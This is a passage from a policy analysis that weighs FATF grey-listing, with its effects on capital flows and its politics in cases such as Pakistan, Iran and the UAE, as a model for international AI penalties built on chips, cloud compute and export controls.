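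The newer study covers more listed countries and tests the timing directly, so a finance ministry preparing for a listing should probably plan for a loss of 1-3% of quarterly GDP and treat 7.6% as a bad case. It should expect more trouble if a few foreign banks handle most of the country's payments.

### What returns after delisting

When a country leaves the list, only part of the lost money returns at once. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by 1.4% of quarterly GDP when a country was listed and rose by about 0.9% when it came off. Depending on the type of inflow, 40-70% of the loss returned. Tarvia's capital inflows would fall by about $70 million a quarter when it was listed and recover by about $43 million a quarter when it left.

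They attribute the rest to the cost of rebuilding relationships. A bank that closed Tarvia's account has to investigate the customer again before reopening it, and by then it may have reassigned the staff who knew the country. The EU's slower removals may also contribute. But the estimate covers only about a year after the exit, so it can't rule out a full recovery later.

The data end in 2024, so they also don't cover the latest departures from the grey list, those of South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso in October 2025. South Africa will be a useful test of whether countries with large financial sectors recover faster. Researchers will have to separate the effect of the FATF's decision from the effect of the EU ending its compulsory checks three months later.

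## Whether AI has a penalty as strong as lost bank access

Grey-listing hurts a small country because foreign banks can drop it and lose little business. For AI, the closest equivalents to bank access are advanced chips and rented computing power. Withholding them would put real pressure on most countries, but the United States and China could largely escape it.

### Why dollar payments are a chokepoint

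When an importer in Tarvia pays an Indian supplier in dollars, the money normally passes through banks in New York, although neither company is American. This service, dollar clearing, has four features that make its loss a severe penalty:

- Nearly every country needs it, because companies around the world trade and borrow in dollars.
- Only a few large banks supply it.
- A bank loses little by refusing a small country's business.
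- US law punishes banks that are careless about whom they serve.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why global networks end up with so few suppliers. A newcomer gains most by joining the system everyone else already uses, so a few hubs keep growing. SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted faster, more secure messages and did not plan to create a tool for coercion.

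A government with authority over a hub can read the traffic to learn what its adversaries are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut adversaries off, which they call the chokepoint effect. But it needs domestic laws and agencies to do either. In their account, the United States could obtain data from American internet companies but had no institutions to make those companies shut other countries out. A government therefore can't automatically impose a penalty just because the leading AI companies are on its territory.

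The theory fits chips less well than payments. A bank has to use the same payment system as the banks it deals with, whereas a data centre can use different chips from other data centres. Nvidia's software ties customers to its chips to some extent, but a country that loses access to them can switch to a worse supplier and keep operating.

### The run on Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau, of helping North Korea launder money. Under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can declare a foreign bank or country a "primary money laundering concern" and then require American banks to take measures ranging from extra record-keeping to closing correspondent accounts. It had already used this power against Myanmar, Nauru and Ukraine, the three countries against which the FATF called for countermeasures. The US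 Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* only proposed that American banks close their accounts for the Macau bank.

The proposal alone led customers to withdraw $133 million of the bank's $390 million in deposits within six days, and the Macau government took control of the bank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No more gambling on North Korea*. The following February, regulators in Macau froze $25 million in North Korean accounts. Other banks took fright, which largely cut North Korea off from international trade. A British banker in Pyongyang said a lot of legitimate business suffered too.

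The banks' fear was hard to reverse. The South China Morning Post reported that when negotiators later tried to return the $25 million so that nuclear talks could move ahead, banks in mainland China did not want to get involved, and Beijing said it could not force them. Although China was on good terms with North Korea, its banks apparently worried more about the US Treasury than about disappointing their own government.

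The Treasury had chosen an easy target, though. An accountant in Macau told the Los Angeles Times that it was a bank "everybody could afford to lose". Restrictions on dollar access can also be evaded. In *Secondary Sanctions Against Chinese Institutions*, the former Treasury official Zarate (2017) described a Chinese network that allegedly moved at least $75 million through the US financial system between 2009 and 2015 while helping North Korea evade sanctions. China accounted for about 90% of North Korea's trade, and Zarate warned that a direct financial confrontation with China would probably backfire. An AI penalty could therefore be evaded in some cases and still be as strong as the loss of dollar access, but a large country protecting the target can weaken either penalty.

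### Five candidates for AI

None of the obvious candidates for an AI penalty has all four features of dollar clearing.

| | Who needs it | Who supplies it | Cost of refusing a customer | Penalty for a careless supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing | Nearly every country | A few large banks | Low for a small country | Heavy fines |
| Chipmaking tools | The few countries that make advanced chips | A few companies, such as ASML | High | Export-control penalties |
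| AI chips | Countries that build AI data centres | Nvidia and a few rivals | High | Export-control penalties |
| Cloud computing | Most countries | Mostly American companies | Low for a small customer, high for a developer | Narrow, and mostly new |
| Leading AI models | Many businesses and governments | A few developers | Low for most customers | Little so far |
| Markets for AI products | Exporters | Governments of large markets | High for the importing country | Depends on the ban |

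ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Denying a country these machines can hold back its chip industry for years, but it would hardly affect Tarvia, which has no chip industry.

Tarvia would notice if it couldn't buy chips for a planned data centre. But chips keep working for years after they are sold, so a government that expected a listing could stock up. It couldn't do the same with bank access, because a bank has to process each payment. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a seller can't take back an exported chip or control its use, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. This makes cloud computing the nearest equivalent to correspondent banking.

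Developers can also switch off access to models they run on their own computers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training, and found commercial technology for 15 of them. The methods work best against an ordinary customer of a cooperative company. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and a user with a copy of the model can train it further to remove its built-in restrictions.

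Import bans, which Trager and colleagues propose, rely on the size of a country's market instead of its control of a hub.

### Knowing who rents the chips

A cloud company can refuse a dangerous customer only if it knows who the customer is. Egan and Heim propose customer checks like those in Microsoft's plan, and their scheme would let the US government order a provider to deny access. They oppose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because it would cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own supply.

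Providers already record how many hours each customer uses each chip, because they charge for it. They can convert these chip-hours into an estimate of training compute without looking at the customer's data. Suppose a government wants to know about any customer that uses more than 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip-hour is then 1.44 × 10^18 operations, and the customer reaches the threshold after about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A warning at half the threshold would come after about two weeks.

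If the customer split the work evenly between three providers, each would see only a third of the threshold and none would send a warning. A national agency could add up the reports, as financial intelligence units do with reports from banks, but the customer could also use providers in different countries. An international body could help because its members could agree to share reports on customers that approach the threshold.

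Engineers could also build controls into the chips, which would work in privately owned data centres too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms, including some that rely on records outside the chip. Providers' billing records are ready to use. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power and network use has reached 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

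The mechanisms an international agreement would need most are the least mature. They include a meter that counts a chip's operations and a cap that stops the chip when it reaches a limit. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If work started in early 2027, they would be widespread between about mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chip production may have spread to countries that refuse to install the mechanisms.

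### The American chip controls

The United States already uses advanced chips as a chokepoint, which is the best evidence that AI has one. It claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. The United States therefore has both the authority over the hub and the institutions that Farrell and Newman consider necessary.

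Until recently, Chinese companies could rent the chips that they weren't allowed to buy, a large gap in these controls that Egan and Heim described in 2023. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold.

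Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is the closest AI equivalent to the one against Banco Delta Asia. A Malaysian operator that keeps a large Chinese customer without a licence may lose its supply of new chips and, as a result, the rest of its business.

By 5 December, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of these deals may still go ahead once the companies have licences, so the total is better evidence of how quickly the threat worked than of how much business will finally be lost.

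The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for buyers that have American headquarters. BIS named these five countries because it considered them likely routes for diverting chips. This looks something like a grey list, but one government drew it up alone, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Norvane could have the world's best AI regulator and still be added to the list if smugglers used its ports. An AI body could use the same penalty only if it persuaded the American government to consider its ratings when granting licences.

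### Where the controls leak

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be at least 750,000 to a million chips. Smugglers have to get each chip across the border only once, unlike money launderers, who have to get past a bank with every payment.

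Controls also give their targets a reason to build substitutes. Farrell and Newman recall that Germany tried to develop wireless communication because Britain dominated undersea cables. SWIFT began partly because banks feared depending on a system owned by one New York competitor. Chinese companies such as Huawei already make AI chips. The November rule is meant to hold them back by limiting how chip factories can handle advanced designs from companies that BIS has not approved. The rule may slow Chinese chipmakers, but it also makes their success more valuable to China.

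Companies that own their computing power have no cloud provider to cut them off. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records on their own use of chips as they would on a customer's, though each company would then be reporting on itself.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download, offer another way around the cloud companies. *Beyond Training* cites one researcher who thinks that efficient open-weight models have made chokepoints on computing power partly obsolete. If American developers cut off Tarvia's hospitals, the hospitals could download a slightly weaker Chinese model. They would still need chips to run it, so withholding both models and chips would hurt more than withholding either alone.

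A company can also copy some of a rival's progress through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Getting better at spotting customers who collect outputs for training could widen American companies' lead if the official is right, but would change much less if distillation is only one factor among several.

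These leaks help a large and determined state much more than a small one. China has its own chip designers and model developers, and its market is big enough to make smuggling worthwhile. Tarvia would mostly have to buy what China was willing to sell, so China's cooperation would be valuable to any AI body that wanted its listings to work as penalties.

### Who would act without an order

American officials never had to order other foreign banks to avoid North Korea. An AI listing would have a similar effect only if some companies had their own reasons to avoid a listed country, and chipmakers have few. The New York bank gave up only $500,000 a year in fees when it dropped Tarvia's largest bank. If Nvidia sold 10,000 chips to Tarvia at $30,000 each, it would take in $300 million, as much as a very large fine, so it would have good reason to look for a lawful way to keep the customer.

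Cloud companies would probably drop small customers more readily than large ones. A company that had to investigate every customer in Tarvia might decide that a local start-up wasn't worth the trouble, but it would fight much harder to keep Norvane's frontier developer, which might be one of its biggest customers. If cloud companies were left to decide, the penalty would fall on Tarvia's start-ups, which pose little risk, and spare the developer whose safety worries other countries.

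Insurers might charge more to cover AI accidents in a listed country, but only if they thought a listing predicted claims. They have decades of records on fires and car crashes but very few records on frontier AI. An AI body could help by publishing the evidence behind its ratings, such as the number of incidents a developer failed to report, so insurers could compare it with later losses.

Shareholders in AI companies have less reason to be cautious, because a developer that skips safety tests may release its product sooner. Lenders to data centres seem more likely to be cautious, because they lose money if the operator can't repay but don't share in the profits if the data centre does very well. If a listing might stop a country from buying new chips, a bank would have reason to charge more for a ten-year loan to a data centre there. The bank wouldn't need an order to do this, but it would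 do so only after governments had shown that they would withhold the chips.

Governments could make cloud companies as cautious as banks by fining those that carelessly serve unlicensed developers. The fines would have to be large compared with the revenue a developer brings in. They would also encourage cloud companies to drop harmless customers, as banks do.

The reason for a listing also matters. Zarate argued that when sanctions target conduct that violates accepted norms, companies worried about their reputations would add to the effect. A cloud company could more easily justify to its shareholders leaving a country that hid AI accidents than leaving one that had lost a trade dispute.

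### Whether a listing could bind the United States or China

American controls on advanced chips depend mainly on where a company comes from. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. The controls may slow a Chinese developer down, but they give it no reason to become safer, because it can't escape the licence requirement by testing its models more carefully.

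There is also little left to threaten China with, because a penalty works best before it is used and the United States has already restricted China's access to the best American chips. An AI body could instead offer to have the restrictions eased. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule that BIS published in January 2026, suggests how this might work. It moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require the buyer to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

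A licence could also require the buyer to accept safety audits. Chinese developers might agree while American chips remained much better than Chinese ones, but the offer would lose value as Chinese chips improved. The United States would also have to put safety ahead of its lead over China, and its recent policy shows little sign of that. The US has tightened and relaxed controls several times for reasons unrelated to how well China supervises AI. In November 2025, for example, it suspended for a year a rule it had published six weeks earlier, which extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025). A Chinese developer that invested in audits couldn't be sure of continued access to the chips.

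The United States would be even harder to penalise, because no other country controls American developers' chips and cloud services to the same degree. ASML is based in the Netherlands, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips, including memory, that American companies need. Farrell and Newman note that when a few countries share the hubs, they may have to act together. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments rely on the United States for trade and security, so they are very unlikely to jointly refuse to supply it.

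The EU could more realistically restrict sales of models from developers that break its rules. This could cost an American company a good deal of revenue, and the AI Act is already the kind of law the EU would need. But European businesses would lose some of the best models and Washington might retaliate, while a New York bank that drops Tarvia faces no comparable consequences.

An AI listing could therefore put the most pressure on countries that depend on the AI powers, such as those that host large data centres for foreign developers. This would have some value even if the listing could not influence the United States and China. Developers that wanted to avoid strict rules at home would have fewer places to go, and thieves would find fewer data-centre operators willing to run a stolen model. The two powers might support such a penalty because neither wants a criminal group to have a frontier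 model. To apply it to each other, they would have to agree on terms for granting access to chips or markets in return for good supervision, and each would have to trust the other to keep to those terms.

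## Politics in listing decisions

Because a listing can be so costly, governments lobby hard over which countries the FATF lists. The plenary meets behind closed doors, so most accounts of the bargaining come from newspapers quoting unnamed officials, often from countries with a stake in the result.

### How a few members can block a listing

The plenary makes every decision to grey-list a country or take it off the list by consensus, according to the FATF (2025). In practice, members that stay silent count as agreeing. The paragraph on consensus in the FATF's *Mandate* (2019) does not specify how many objections block a decision. But domain-b's *FATF puts Pakistan on grey list for terror financing* (2018) reported that one was not enough to block a listing, and The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, put the minimum for escaping the blacklist at three.

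Press reports of four decisions on Pakistan fit these numbers.

| Date | Proposal | Reported positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2018 | Return Pakistan to the grey list | China, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and others object | No consensus |
| 22 February 2018 | The same | Only Türkiye objects | Agreed |
| February 2020 | Move Pakistan to the blacklist | China, Malaysia and Türkiye support Pakistan | Pakistan stays on the grey list |
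| October 2020 | Remove Pakistan from the grey list | Only Türkiye is in favour | Pakistan stays on the grey list |

The FATF decides by consensus, which makes a country's listing status hard to change. Pakistan could stay off the blacklist with the support of three members, but it needed nearly every member's consent to leave the grey list. The FATF's current Procedures reduce this effect by making it hard to overturn proposals that a Joint Group has agreed.

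### Pakistan, 2018-2022

The United States and Britain nominated Pakistan for the grey list in January 2018, and France and Germany joined them. Pakistan had previously been on the list from 2012 to 2015. According to The Hindu, the four governments argued that Pakistan had the right laws but did not enforce them well enough. Dawn reported that their main concern was that groups under UN sanctions still operated openly and that Hafiz Saeed, the head of one such group, could hold rallies and raise money. Pakistan replied that it had dealt with most of these concerns before it left the list in 2015, and that the nomination procedure was unprecedented.

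The first discussion, on a Tuesday, ended without consensus, and Pakistan's foreign minister announced a three-month reprieve. Over the next two days the United States lobbied Saudi Arabia, Germany lobbied the Gulf Co-operation Council and India lobbied Russia. Sharma, writing for India's Tribune News Service, reported that Indian officials also offered to support China's bid for the FATF vice-presidency in return for its vote on Pakistan. Shortly before the meeting, Pakistan had announced that it would send troops to Saudi Arabia, which Dawn described as an effort to win the Gulf vote. By Thursday night only Türkiye still objected.

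Pakistan's controls can hardly have changed between Tuesday and Thursday, so diplomacy decided the outcome. The complaints against Pakistan could still have been true. Saeed held a rally that same week, and a Pakistani court convicted him in February 2020, days before another plenary. But the members that agreed to list Pakistan had no recent ratings to go by, because its next full evaluation was not due until 2019-2020.

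The FATF formally added Pakistan to its grey list in June 2018 with a plan of 27 items. Kuwait's plan has three and Iraq's has nine. By October 2020 Pakistan had largely dealt with 21 of the 27, according to *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Most of the rest concerned terrorist financing, over which Pakistan's army had more control than its civilian government. Pakistan had reportedly hired lobbyists in Washington to help get it off the list, while India pressed members to keep it on.

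India had also consistently lobbied for a blacklisting, according to The Express Tribune's *FATF ‘recognises Pakistan’s efforts’ to fulfil action plan* (2020). The published action plan made a blacklisting harder to justify. *Pakistan not yet off the FATF hook* (Rana, 2021) reported that the FATF ruled one out because Pakistan had met most of its conditions. By then Pakistan had completed 30 of 34 items, including seven added by a second plan. But completing most items doesn't entitle a country to leave the grey list, and Pakistan stayed on it until October 2022.

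### Iran since 2016

Iran committed to an action plan in June 2016, and the FATF suspended its countermeasures against the country. RUSI describes this relief as part of the improvement in relations that followed the 2015 nuclear deal. The FATF's *Public Statement June 2019* (2019) still called for stricter checks on customers from Iran. By then Iran had introduced cash declarations and amended its law on terrorist financing. In February 2020 the FATF restored the countermeasures because Iran had not done enough.

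The FATF suspended its countermeasures against Iran when the country's relations with the West were improving, which critics can cite as a sign of political influence. But the FATF kept them suspended for almost two years after the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018. If the US government had controlled the decision, the FATF would probably have reimposed them sooner.

More recently, Iran has tried to meet the FATF's conditions. In the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025), members promised to decide on "next steps", possibly including a new suspension, if Iran ratified and implemented two UN conventions in line with FATF standards. Iran reported on its ratifications in January 2026. In June, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) called Iran's reservations "overly broad" and noted that Iran had not addressed most of the 2016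 plan.

The FATF plenary kept Iran on the blacklist on 30 October 2026, when Iran was in conflict with the United States and under an American naval blockade. Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns* reports that the FATF credited Iran with a new framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets, but found "fundamental deficiencies" in how it criminalises terrorist financing.

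These grounds are easier to check than most, because a lawyer can read Iran's reservations and criminal code. The reward for reform is much less clear, because the FATF promised only to consider lifting the countermeasures. That must make it harder for Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, who favours cooperation, to persuade the hardliners who oppose it.

### Russia's suspension

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the FATF issued at least three statements condemning the invasion and excluded Russia from leadership and advisory roles (Zerden, 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*). It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion. It said the war violated its principles (The Wire, 2023). The suspension was still in force in June 2026.

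Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to list Russia as well, but the FATF has not done so. Countries friendly to Russia may have prevented it. China is a member, and if press reports about blocking are right, it would have needed only a couple of allies. Another possible reason is that a listing is supposed to rest on evidence about how well a country supervises its banks, and the invasion was not evidence of that kind. The plenary's deliberations are secret, so it is impossible to tell how much each reason mattered. Russia is, however, on the EU's separate list.

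Afghanistan, which is on the EU's list but on neither of the FATF's, is a harder case for the FATF to explain. Zerden, a former US Treasury official, notes that after the Taliban took power in 2021, people under UN terrorism sanctions controlled the central bank, and the country's financial intelligence unit stopped working. The FATF responded with what Zerden calls a mild statement.

### The United Arab Emirates, 2022-2024

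The FATF grey-listed the Emirates in March 2022, a few months after Türkiye. Zerden treats both decisions as signs of the FATF's independence, because Türkiye belongs to NATO and both governments had tried to reform. The FATF removed the Emirates from the list in February 2024 for "significant progress", along with Barbados, Gibraltar and Uganda (FATF (2024)).

The removal was more controversial than the listing, and the European Parliament opposed a matching removal from the EU's list. Lewis, a former head of the FATF's secretariat who now works for the consultancy Kroll, defended the FATF's process during the dispute, arguing that a country leaves the list only after several years of work, starting with its evaluation.

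The time the Emirates spent on the list gives little reason to suspect a favour. The country left after just under two years, but Algeria, which has much less financial influence, left after only 20 months. The quality of the reforms is harder to judge from outside. The Parliament's objection is better evidence that elected politicians distrusted the decision than that the assessors were wrong. Politics has also affected the EU's own lists. In 2019 its member states rejected the first list that the Commission drew up by its own method.

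### Whether allies get off lightly

Individual cases can't show whether the FATF generally favours some countries. A proper test would compare how it treats countries with similar ratings. Suppose 40 countries cross the FATF's thresholds, and half are American allies. If the FATF listed eight of the allies and 14 of the others, and the allies had not reformed faster during their observation year, that would be strong evidence of favouritism.

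Existing studies only partly test whether politics affects listing decisions. Morse, whose book on the FATF was reviewed by Zerden, counted at least 18 official US allies that had appeared on the grey list. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* puts the number of countries ever listed at 87, so allies make up at least a fifth of them. An alliance with the United States therefore doesn't guarantee protection from listing. But the count leaves out allies that had equally bad ratings and weren't listed, so it can't show that the FATF treats allies and other countries alike.

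Bias could also enter earlier, through the ratings. In *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, Littrell (2021) ranked 106 countries by their FATF ratings and ran regressions on the 61 with white or black majorities. The regressions controlled for income, size of the economy, small-island status and quality of laws, and included a separate term for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Black-majority countries still ranked 22 places lower on effectiveness, while the difference on technical compliance was small and could have been due to chance. The United States ranked 77th on technical compliance but fourth on effectiveness.

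Biased assessors would produce this pattern, because effectiveness ratings depend more on their judgement. But the regressions include no measure of how much money laundering a country has or how well its courts work, and either could explain part of the gap without any bias. The paper also does not test whether alliances matter. Littrell concedes that fitting so many variables to 61 countries could draw the criticism that the analysis forces a result from the data. Littrell also worked at the central bank of The Bahamas, a country the FATF has listed, although the paper presents a personal view.

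Researchers disagree about how closely listings follow ratings. Littrell calls the grey list a "semi-automatic" product of the ratings, whereas *Data Dive*, by the commercial research firm VIXIO, finds that listings and ratings typically don't match. VIXIO combined all 51 ratings into one score per country, which is not how the FATF's thresholds work, so many of the mismatches could arise without political interference.

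### How often members are listed

The FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland in October 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. When it grey-listed Malta in 2021, before Türkiye, a critic complained that members had never named and shamed one of their own, according to BusinessNow.mt, although Iceland had already been listed.

Members are still on the list less often than other countries. In February 2023, two of the grey list's 23 entries were members. That was about 5% of member countries, compared with roughly 13% of the others. Members' much better effectiveness ratings could explain a gap of this size. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) finds that wealth and size are the main predictors of compliance, and most members are rich or large.

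Brazil is better evidence of special treatment. Its evaluation in June 2010 found serious deficiencies, especially on terrorist financing, and in February 2016 the FATF expressed "deep concerns" that it had still not fixed them. Members took up the matter as a "membership concern" at the October 2019 plenary, where they also grey-listed Iceland (FATF (2019)). Because Brazil was not listed, it had nine years to fix its laws without banks reacting to a listing. The threat to its membership may have worked in the end, but a country outside the FATF would have faced listing instead.

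### Rules that would leave less room for politics

The FATF argues that published ratings, action plans and visits leave little room for favours. This argument is most convincing once a country has a plan, because outsiders can follow its progress. Pakistan's published score helped protect it from the blacklist. Members have more freedom when choosing which countries to nominate and deciding whether a country has done enough.

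Fixed thresholds probably helped the FATF list the United Arab Emirates, a rich state with powerful friends. They did not constrain the decisions to list Pakistan, because a nomination bypasses them, or Iran, which has no evaluation ratings in Fracassi and colleagues' data. An AI body that accepted emergency nominations could require assessors to carry out a quick review before any listing. If a rival nominated Norvane, the imaginary country with one frontier developer, assessors would first check its incident reports and its regulator against the usual thresholds. The equivalent for Pakistan would have been to hold its evaluation a year or two earlier.

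Publishing the reasons for a decision is useful only if the body also explains what will happen next. Iran knows which conventions it must implement but not whether doing so would end the countermeasures. An AI body could, for example, promise in advance to lift a restriction on chip sales within three months of a successful audit. It should also announce its decisions promptly. Sharma reported that the FATF removed Pakistan's name from the summary of the February 2018 meeting after the news leaked, which left banks and investors to rely on rumours until June.

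A recusal rule would keep a country's rivals out of decisions about it. Under consensus, it would have made little difference to Pakistan's listing, since India was not one of the four nominators and worked for the listing outside the meeting. Recusal would matter more when a country tries to leave the list, because a hostile member can then hold out for more reforms. It would also matter for whoever chairs the discussion. The Mandate requires the president to serve only the FATF, but its paragraphs on the vice-president, who can stand in for the president, contain no such duty. The current vice-president, Vivek Aggarwal, used to lead India's delegation. This is not evidence of bias, but a recusal rule would spare both him and the FATF suspicion if Pakistan came up for review again.

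An AI body should also keep disputes about membership apart from safety ratings. The FATF did this with Russia, so banks can still read its lists as a judgement about financial controls. If Norvane invaded a neighbour, an AI body could take away its vote while continuing to review its developer, whose models would be as dangerous as before. But Brazil's case shows how a separate membership procedure can keep a member off the list. To prevent this, a member that crossed the thresholds would have to face listing even while the body was discussing its membership.

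None of these rules would stop governments from trading votes for unrelated favours, as India and China reportedly did. In AI the favours could be much larger, since the United States could offer a wavering member a licence for advanced chips. One remedy is to extend the FATF's rule for Joint Group findings, so that a listing recommended by independent assessors takes effect unless the members agree to reject it. Three friendly members could then no longer block a country's listing, so nobody would need to offer them favours for their consent. The United States and China would have the most to lose from such a rule, so they would probably join only if it exempted them or if each thought the other more likely to be listed.

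## Who sets the rules and who bears the cost

A government that wants to contest a listing needs support from some of the FATF's 40 members, but most governments don't belong to it. Of the 38 countries and territories on the FATF's list of members, 18 are European, not counting Russia and Türkiye. South Africa is the only African member, and there are no Caribbean members.

The arrangement is hard to defend from Tarvia's point of view. Officials from mostly richer countries agree on the rules in Paris without a vote in any parliament. Tarvia's parliament votes later, when refusing could drive away the country's foreign banks. The rules suit economies where, unlike in Tarvia, nearly everybody has a bank account and an identity card. If the FATF lists Tarvia unfairly, no court can overturn the decision.

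U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a review of the small literature on the subject, reports similar complaints from researchers and African institutions. It cites Van Duyne and colleagues, who object that the plenary has the final word and that countries have no formal way to dispute its decisions. They see a serious lack of separation of powers, because the same body sets the policy and judges who has followed it. David Lewis, the secretariat's former head, also complained after leaving of constant pressure to give posts to members' own staff instead of the winners of open competitions.

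Most small states can't join the Financial Action Task Force, however good their controls are, because members have to be "strategically important". Tsingou (2005), in *Global governance and transnational financial crime*, describes a system in which the G7 countries "upload" their preferred rules to the global level and developing countries "download" them. American officials told Tsingou in 2004 that fair competition was an important reason for making the rules global. Fair competition is a reasonable aim, but it helps the large financial centres more than the countries that have to tighten their rules.

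Developing countries tried to move rule-making on money laundering to the UN, where they had a vote. At a UN crime conference in Bangkok in 2005, they pushed for a treaty on the subject. Many of them thought the FATF dealt mostly with banks and did too little about dirty money in property. According to Tsingou, the core countries blocked the treaty and kept the focus on the FATF's standards.

### The defence

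The people who write rules against money laundering need to know how banks and launderers work, and countries with large financial centres employ many people who do. Giving every jurisdiction an equal vote could also weaken the rules. U4 cites Stephenson (2021), who warns of "watering down" and thinks the content of the standards matters more than who votes on them. If 200 governments had to reach consensus, a single country that relied on income from secret companies could block a rule against them.

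Countries outside the membership have a voice through the regional bodies, and the FATF states in its principles that it depends on their input as much as on its members'. U4 found little public evidence of how this works in practice. In one case, Namibia raised poaching with the regional body for eastern and southern Africa, which studied how wildlife criminals launder their profits. But that was a regional project, and Moraes (2022), another of U4's sources, finds that the regional bodies' contribution goes disproportionately into checking compliance.

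The UN Security Council lent the FATF some authority by making one of its standards legally binding. But the Council has only 15 members, so its support gives Tarvia little more say than before.

The best argument for the FATF is that it quickly produced standards that nearly every country has accepted, while universal bodies have moved more slowly. But the comparison is unfair to the UN in one respect, because nobody knows what a UN treaty on money laundering would have achieved after the FATF's leading members kept developing countries from pursuing one.

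Nance (2018), whose work U4 summarises, takes a more favourable view of how the FATF uses its power, calling it "experimentalist governance", in which countries work towards broad goals in their own ways, compare results and revise the standards as they learn. The FATF's treatment of simplified checks fits this description, but the FATF was slow to learn. It acknowledged in 2021 that making these checks optional might be deterring countries from using them, and changed the rule only in 2025.

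Hülsse (2008), in *Even clubs can't do without legitimacy*, argues that a body like the FATF need not choose between legitimacy and effectiveness, because countries comply only formally with rules they don't accept. In Hülsse's account, the first blacklist greatly improved compliance, but the FATF suspended it because critics called it illegitimate. Some governments threatened with sanctions rushed laws through and then failed to apply them for lack of political will, money and technical knowledge, according to a report by the UN's Office of the Special Adviser on Africa that U4 cites.

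Only the lack of will clearly supports Hülsse's argument, because a country without trained investigators can't enforce even a rule it likes. The FATF's own members wrote the rules on customer checks, yet in the previous round of reviews none of them got a passing grade for how well businesses applied those rules. A fairer process might make governments more willing to enforce the standards, but it wouldn't close most of the gap between laws and results.

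### What compliance costs a poor country

*Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* (Sharman 2008), whose subtitle calls such systems a "luxury good", argues that the standards burden poor countries relatively more than rich ones. One reason is that some costs hardly depend on a country's size. Every country needs a financial intelligence unit, bank supervisors and prosecutors who can trace laundered money. If the smallest workable system costs $6 million a year, a country of 30 million people pays 20 cents per person and an island of 300,000 pays $20.

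The African Union Commission says that many African governments lack the expertise to track illicit money and that not all can afford to apply the standards in full. It also points out that some countries belong to no regional body. Neighbours in the same economic community can therefore have different rules, which criminals can exploit.

Poor countries could get more from the money they spend on anti-money-laundering systems. Sharman argues that these systems could be highly effective against corruption, with the greatest benefits in the developing world, but that governments have generally failed to use them that way. In Tarvia, a bank that examined a minister's account properly might find money stolen from the road budget. A minister who has stolen money has little reason to want that check, so the country pays for the system and loses much of the benefit. *Global anti-money laundering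 regulation*, a collection of studies on developing countries, likewise attributes the problem to weak institutions and corruption at home as well as pressure from abroad.

De Koker (2022), in *Regulatory impact assessment*, notes that nobody planned for the FATF to become the global standard setter, and argues for assessing the impact of its rules. If the FATF published an estimate of what each new rule would cost countries of different sizes, members would at least know what they were asking of a small island state before agreeing to the rule.

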